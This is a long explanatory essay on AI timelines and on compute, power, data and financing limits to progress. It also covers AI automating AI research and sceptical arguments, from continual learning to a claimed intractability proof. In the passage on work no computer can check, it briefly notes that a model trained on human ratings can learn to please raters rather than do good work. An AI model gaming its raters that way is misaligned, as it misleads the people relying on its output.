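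Superforecasters do well in politics partly by assuming that things will stay much as they are, but this makes them less accurate when the thing they are predicting grows exponentially. It may also explain why they differed from specialists in AI forecasting in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The specialists gave a median of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, but this is less than the threefold speed-up in the study and covers only one company.

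The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that its members expect far less from AI than the heads of AI companies, but still a great deal. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert thinks that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as a "technology of the century", which would already rule out a technologically mediocre century.

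The experts disagree widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would meet a demanding definition of AGI, which requires it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so the superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group.

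The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel puts the chance of that at about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%. This is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The panel therefore leans towards the claim that AI will stay below this very high standard until mid-century, but gives only about a 20% chance that it will stay below it until 2100. The institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

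### A misreported chance of slow progress

LEAP also appeared to give a direct probability of slow progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, stated that the average expert gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario for 2030 and a 23% chance to a rapid one. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant without transformative effects. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks.

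*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these figures were predictions of what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of events, not probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 28% of colleagues to call it slow. The institute corrected its wording after the complaint.

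The same critic considered even the slow scenario extremely ambitious. Anyone who expects AI to stop improving would still have to choose it, because it is the slowest of the three. The 28% therefore includes both people who foresee a stall and people who foresee several more years of useful advances, so it can't serve as an estimate for either group.

### Metaculus and the pessimism of 2025

During 2025, Metaculus forecasters pushed back their forecast for the first general AI system by more than two years, to November 2033. Wiblin attributes much of the delay to disappointment with reasoning models. Training on mathematics and code mostly didn't make models good at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event, as people had hoped. There also weren't enough chips in the world to let models spend ten times longer on ordinary questions. Many analysts therefore expected slower progress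 in 2026.

The slowdown did not appear on Epoch's capability index. By July 2026 the Metaculus date had moved earlier, to October 2032, reversing almost half of the previous delay. These forecasts react quickly to news, so a change of a year or two in either direction is weak evidence about the long run.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and progress then accelerates enormously. The title misled many readers about what the authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year but that his median was 2028. The other authors had later medians, and Scott Alexander, one of them, suggested reading the story as a fast scenario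 at about the 80th percentile.

The group has changed its dates repeatedly since then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. According to Wiblin, this was partly because the first version did not account for improvements getting harder to find as a field advances.

The dates soon moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had changed two important inputs. He now thought time horizons doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for automated coding from three years to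 one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much these inputs matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and a working year has about 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or almost six years at the slower rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or less than four years at the faster rate. The group's dates are earlier because its model lets growth accelerate. The group had data to support its change in doubling time, but it changed the required horizon on judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding.

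The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in the company's pace of progress. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Anthropic had reached that level five months earlier than the company in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

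*AI 2027* does much worse on the measure Naam prefers, the length of real tasks that agents complete. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers are far below the scenario's path, and he finds the gap is growing. Both assessments can be correct, because AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks under supervision while still failing at long ones alone. But the five-month lead relies on a single, uncertain estimate from METR. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

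Even people who accept METR's findings disagree about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thezvi puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### The current range

The forecasts now differ by more than 70 years, though much of the difference comes from what each one predicts.

| Source and date of forecast | Milestone | Date |
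|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
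| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

Official bodies have been more reluctant to choose a date. The International AI Safety Report lists a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as plausible, along with steady progress and acceleration. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues also includes a stall among its scenarios for 2030. Calling a scenario plausible is a weak claim, and presenting several together does not mean they are equally likely.

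In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later dates or never. His main reasons for allowing dates after 2045 are the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and his respect for intelligent people who expect slow change. He has more specific reasons for a shorter delay: AI might be unable to keep learning on the job, there is less training data at the top of the human range, and the world may run short of computing power around 2028.

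## Could chips, power, data or money run out?

AI companies have improved their models partly by using far more chips, electricity and money each year, and they can't keep doing that forever. On current estimates, the growth of computing power at the leading companies will probably slow around 2029. AI progress would then slow too, but how much depends on how far better methods can make up the difference.

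### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

Since capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, developers have to multiply their compute by the same factor every year to improve at a steady rate. Epoch AI estimates that this factor has been about five for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, compute grows 3,125-fold in five years.

Better chips can supply only a small part of this. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Over five years, that is a factor of 1.3^5, or 3.7. Larger budgets have to supply the rest:

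3,125 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 840

A company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would have to spend $840 billion on one in five years.

Companies can also move chips from other work to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Moving the rest to those runs would increase their compute tenfold, but only once, and would leave none for experiments.

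Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays within a training run) would probably permit a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times the largest run Epoch knows of, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. A 400-fold increase in five years is a factor of 3.3 a year. So even this fairly optimistic study implies that training compute will grow more slowly than the recent factor of five a year, with about a quarter less progress from compute each year.

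### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further recently, but that slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But Epoch estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models, or systems that choose advertisements and videos.

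This spare capacity can't last long. If the two companies keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, their share will grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 100% during 2029. In practice they would run short earlier, because Google, Meta and others want the same chips. After that, the leading companies' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. If its growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the yearly progress from compute would fall by about a third. This would be a slowdown, but Epoch explicitly rejects the idea that progress would stop in 2029, since companies could still buy better chips and train new models.

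Memory speed is a separate limit. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. This slows both responses to customers and reinforcement learning, which takes huge numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that AI chips' combined memory speed is growing 4.1-fold a year and their calculating speed 3.4-fold, while demand for text from models is growing about tenfold.

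The demand figure is weak because it mixes large models with small ones. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI chips could have run a trillion-parameter model for every user, if most requests were short. Agents are harder to serve because they work with very long texts, but better chips and software are helping here too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

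So far the shortage has caused higher prices and rationing. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic customers faced usage limits and outages. These problems don't stop research, but a chip that is serving customers can't be used for experiments.

### Electricity and construction

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity per watt at the largest site has therefore grown by about 40% a year.

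In April 2025 Epoch forecast that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine large nuclear reactors, and Epoch considered power a more likely constraint than chips or capital. The site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, one of the largest in 2026, has about 1.1 gigawatts. If site capacity doubled every ten months from that level, it would reach 9 gigawatts in about two and a half years, somewhat earlier than Epoch forecast.

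Companies don't need all their power in one place. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each use about a third of AI's electricity. Serving users works well from many smaller sites, so a local power shortage is more likely to delay a particular data centre than to hold back the whole industry.

But delays may also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long each kind of expansion takes.

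| Expansion | Investment by one AI company | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

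Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay. Epoch assumed that investors would wait to see what one expansion earned before paying for the next. On that assumption, a company would first have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large.

Investment has grown faster than the forecast assumed. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's compute, measured by cost. By November 2026, Epoch found OpenAI's spending on compute growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Builders have also worked faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to build quickly, so the delay will probably matter most once the leading companies have used up the existing factories' capacity. This would add to the slowdown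 expected around 2029.

### Human text and its substitutes

The amount of text people write does not grow fivefold each year. Pre-training is most efficient when developers enlarge the network and the training text by about the same factor. The compute needed rises with the product of the two, so 3,125 times the compute calls for about 56 times as much text (the square root of 3,125). The companies already use much of the text on the internet, so there isn't 56 times as much for them to add.

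Developers have several ways to cope with a shortage of training text. Existing models can write training material, and smaller models learn well from the worked solutions of larger ones. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them rather than more text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. But they list a shortage of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, so economists have not settled whether data will limit progress.

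Scarce text probably contributed to the plateau in pre-training after GPT-4, but companies had also mostly stopped enlarging this stage. OpenAI increased pre-training compute a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and then only tenfold more, for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Text prediction improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, which would be surprising if text were a hard limit. We can't tell from the scarcity of text when progress might stop.

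### Money, and what a bust would do

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Epoch expected total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. In June, Epoch calculated that from the third quarter, these four companies and Oracle would invest more cash than their operations generated. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

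The AI companies' revenue is much smaller but growing very fast. Anthropic was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February. Comparing these figures with $1 trillion exaggerates the gap, because chips last for several years and most of them serve other customers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, less than its annual rate of revenue in May.

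Lenders have been willing to bet on further growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses. Lenders with Broadcom's guarantee mostly accepted 5.75% interest. Those who lent the remaining $4.5 billion without it wanted 8.5%, partly because they are also repaid last.

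Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth, but a panel of executives convened by The Information called capital the main bottleneck. The panellists sell computing power and have to borrow to build it, so they see the shortage of capital at first hand but also have an interest in attracting more. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google also have a weakness, because both companies earn money from the same boom. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt them just when lenders called on them to pay.

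Such a collapse is possible. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a single use, software development. He expects the makers of AI models to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity, which would make it hard to repay a trillion dollars of investment.

A simple calculation shows how a bust would affect the supply of compute. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of existing computing power is less than a year old. Suppose investment then changes suddenly, the computing power each dollar buys keeps rising by 30% a year, and no old chips wear out.

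| Yearly investment after the change | World's AI compute three years later |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 16 times today's |
| Stays flat | 4.1 times |
| Falls by half | 2.6 times |
| Falls by 90% | 1.3 times |

The chips would also remain usable if the companies that own them failed. Anthropic's lenders, for example, hold the equipment as security and could lease it to someone else, probably for less. But struggling AI companies would move chips from research to paying customers. A bust, whose timing nobody can predict, would therefore slow progress for several years, though it would have to be nearly total to stall it through lack of compute.

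Even without a bust, money limits how fast computing power can grow. Epoch calculates that once the leading companies have no more of other people's chips to take over, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment to more than double each year. If investment doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

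### How much would slower compute slow AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The methods improve as researchers run more experiments, which also take compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that:

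future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling each year, its growth would halve. A horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

The three researchers checked one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute, as the theory requires, but levelled off slightly among the largest models.

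They then used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown starts. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still.

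Events since then fit the model poorly. From 2024, horizons doubled about every four months instead of every seven, while OpenAI's compute grew only a little faster than its long-run rate. This may be partly because the model leaves out inference compute, which companies increased sharply in those years. OpenAI has also been spending more than many expected, and plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The size of the delay is therefore doubtful, though there would still be one.

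The most contestable assumption is that better methods depend on compute. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, for a combined factor of 15. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 40% of its earlier pace. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, though, methods would also improve more and more slowly, and progress would gradually fade.

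There is some evidence for this dependence. OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, so its researchers evidently considered experiments worth the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pre-training methods bring a 2.5-fold gain a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that some methods help only with more compute. But the most direct attempt to measure whether researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive.

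Progress also depends on researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to their model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In its original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR likewise expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more investment in methods to make up part of the loss.

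### Are the recent gains too expensive to continue?

Toby Ord argues that a slowdown will come from the way companies now use their compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two ways of improving a reasoning model, which are more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. In the charts OpenAI published for o1, its first such model, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

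In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expects further large increases in reinforcement learning compute to become impractical soon. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Other researchers have estimated that a similar gain would take 1,000 times as much inference compute, and Ord's comparison then implies a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford the first large increases because they had started from almost nothing. Once further increases become impractical, Ord expects gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money each time a model is used.

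Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, but disputes how long the cost of that reasoning stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still a fivefold fall per year. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

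Epoch also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In a separate study of smaller models, a better training method more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning.

Ord is concerned with the cost of new capabilities, so falling prices for old ones do not fully answer him. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he asks whether agents' costs grow as fast as their time horizons. Longer tasks cost more for people too, so a better measure is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no rise in this share across successive frontier models at their 50% horizons. When it limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months.

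This is strong evidence against the claim that recent progress came mainly from spending more on each task, at least for the software tasks METR uses. Ord's point about reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, and it fits the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that progress would slow once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. Better training methods could still offset that slowdown.

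### AI as a source of research effort

Progress also depends on research effort, which AI can now supply. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

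The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share. A larger share of the research work does not necessarily mean faster progress, just as a larger share of code written by AI does not.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. They multiply three quantities:

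- how much better methods become when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when methods improve

If the product exceeds one, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger round. If it is below one, AI still speeds up research, but the speedup fades unless the number of people and the amount of compute keep growing.

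The paper calculates that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimates a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The calculation is rough, as the paper acknowledges, and the 9% comes partly from people's own impressions of how much faster they work. But the effect seems to be growing, so the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

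METR's later finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is consistent with this. Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year at the time, so its progress could speed up even if the feedback was too weak to continue on its own.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two calculations that each take half the compute, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Training then takes about half as much compute, but improving that calculation further saves almost nothing. AI would then have to improve the other calculation, which may be harder to test automatically. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at AI research and other easily checked work but not at most jobs.

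AI researchers also need chips, so a shortage would hold them back. Companies don't publish how much compute their AI researchers use, so outsiders can't estimate this effect. But if each point on the index is adding 15% or more by the time chip supply tightens around 2029, AI progress could keep accelerating even as the supply of new chips slowed.

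## Could today's methods top out below human level?

AI built with today's methods might stop improving before it reaches human level, even with unlimited chips and money. Sceptics have found real weaknesses in these methods, and some had hardly shrunk by late 2026. But none of these weaknesses proves that the methods will top out below human level, and even if they did, decades of stagnation would follow only if nobody found a better method.

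### Learning from few examples

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many as the child has heard.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks this reflects a deeper problem. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes his remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. A textbook chapter, Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training pictures included no sofas. According to the chapter, when a language model seems to learn a new task from a few examples in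 the user's request, it is retrieving one of millions of small procedures it memorised in training. If so, language models will keep failing at truly new tasks, which are part of most jobs.

Comparing word counts exaggerates the child's advantage. Children also see and touch things, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Llama 3's training text covered law, medicine and programming, which few ten-year-olds know. But these differences probably don't account for a factor of 150,000.

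Models that need many examples are expensive to train, but this need only limits what they can learn where examples are scarce. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have also risen steeply, which is evidence against the claim that models merely retrieve old procedures, although some of the gain may come from practice on similar games.

### Learning on the job

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation or in saved notes, but correcting its mistakes doesn't change its weights. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away, partly because models lack this ability.

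A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had the same concern. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel also found models poor at long-term planning and without an organised memory of past events. People get much better at a job over months of working with the same colleagues and clients. A model that can't do this, however capable, won't improve with experience on the job.

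Developers can partly make up for this with software that stores and organises notes. OpenAI's tools for managing working memory helped GPT-6 Astra get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. But that memory only had to last for a single game, while a job requires memory over months.

AI companies have also had little commercial reason to solve continual learning, since they release a new model every few months. A model that kept learning at one customer's office would become a separate copy that the customer had to retrain after every upgrade. So continual learning may be missing because scaling has been more profitable, and companies might work on it much harder if scaling stopped paying off.

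Continual learning would be of limited use, though, if models still needed far more examples than people do. If an employee learns a task after five to ten demonstrations, a system that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, and few managers would be willing to give that many.

### Work that no computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a computer can't reliably score an essay or a business plan. Companies pay people to compare answers instead, but this is slow, and a model can learn to please the raters rather than to do good work. Sceptics therefore claim that models will become superhuman in mathematics and code but stay mediocre at work that requires judgement.

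Mathematics shows how far training with checkable answers can go. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. One contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a particular class of objects. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The verified results still refute the idea that this training only teaches models to repeat known answers, because the solution to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data. They are much weaker evidence about what such training can achieve in fields without automatic checks.

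In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

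The agents managed the work a computer can test and failed at the rest, as the sceptics predict. But there are only two cases, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. NeurIPS itself rejects about three quarters of the papers people submit.

Developers could also train models on scores from other models, which would remove the need for human raters. That works only if the scores are good, and in METR's tests models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, gains on the Remote Labor Index, a set of varied freelance projects, suggest that some skill carries over to work that is hard to check.

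### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. One argument for this view, made in The Yale Review, is that people learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and they care about the results, whereas a language model passively predicts the next word. Without a reliable internal picture of how objects and people behave (a world model), it would make mistakes that no person would.

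Sutskever argued the opposite in 2023, saying that predicting text well forces a network to learn about the world the text describes. For example, knowing that glass breaks makes it easier to predict the next sentence of a story in which someone drops a vase.

The disagreement is easier to settle once we know what kind of limit LeCun is claiming. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. A sceptic might mean that no computer could produce human-level language, that the calculation would take too long, that a particular kind of model can't represent the skill, or that the model could represent it but not learn it from any realistic amount of data.

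When critics coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, they were comparing language models to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. No amount of training could teach an n-gram model to add two numbers of arbitrary length. Neural networks are far more flexible, and a large enough one could in principle contain a world model. Guerzhoy therefore reads LeCun as claiming that networks can't *learn* a world model from text.

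On that reading, developers could keep using neural networks and remove the limit by training them on video or on robots' experience. LeCun's company is trying to build such a system. Household robots work poorly, which supports his claim that text teaches little about physical movement. But even if he is right about text, that is no reason to expect decades without progress.

### Uneven skill that tests hide

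A person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can almost always do a child's arithmetic homework, but it is harder to predict whether an AI system that solves hard problems can also solve easy ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and others argue that standard tests hide this unevenness, often called jagged intelligence.

The Yale Review describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The small ones still count, so he has 190 (44 + 58 + 88). All the models tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

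An ordinary test score can hide weaknesses of this kind. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems, or similar ones, were in that data. In a 2018 study, a network was good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Exams are also designed for people, who haven't memorised a large part of the internet, so a pass may predict much less about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

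Unpredictable mistakes could limit AI's usefulness even if average scores kept rising, because someone would still have to check everything. OpenAI's records from its own researchers are consistent with this possibility, since the length of tasks that agents could finish reliably hardly grew during 2026.

Other evidence suggests that models are improving. Among METR's cleaner software tasks, the length of task that models can complete with 80% success has grown quickly. The models in the Apple study are also old by the standards of the field, and developers often fix individual failures in later versions. According to The Yale Review, however, similar puzzling failures have persisted as models have improved.

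Uneven skill is a better argument against human-level AI than against large economic effects. A system that failed at a tenth of what office workers do would not meet the strict definition of human-level AI, but it could still lead most offices to reorganise their work.

### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

The arguments so far rely on evidence that could change with the next model. A mathematical proof would be much stronger, and *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to provide one. It concludes that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

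They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each piece of data pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. From these examples she must find a program A of limited length that behaves at least slightly more like a person than random choice would:

probability that A's behaviour in s is human-like ≥ human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours + ε(n)

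If, for example, five out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and A must beat that by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies strings of zeros and ones, each paired with a single bit (a zero or a one). Either some short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, which means that the time needed becomes astronomical as the strings get longer. (Like most results of this kind, it relies on a widely believed but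 unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the data from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each bit as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new data from the puzzle. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, no short program can beat chance.
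5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.

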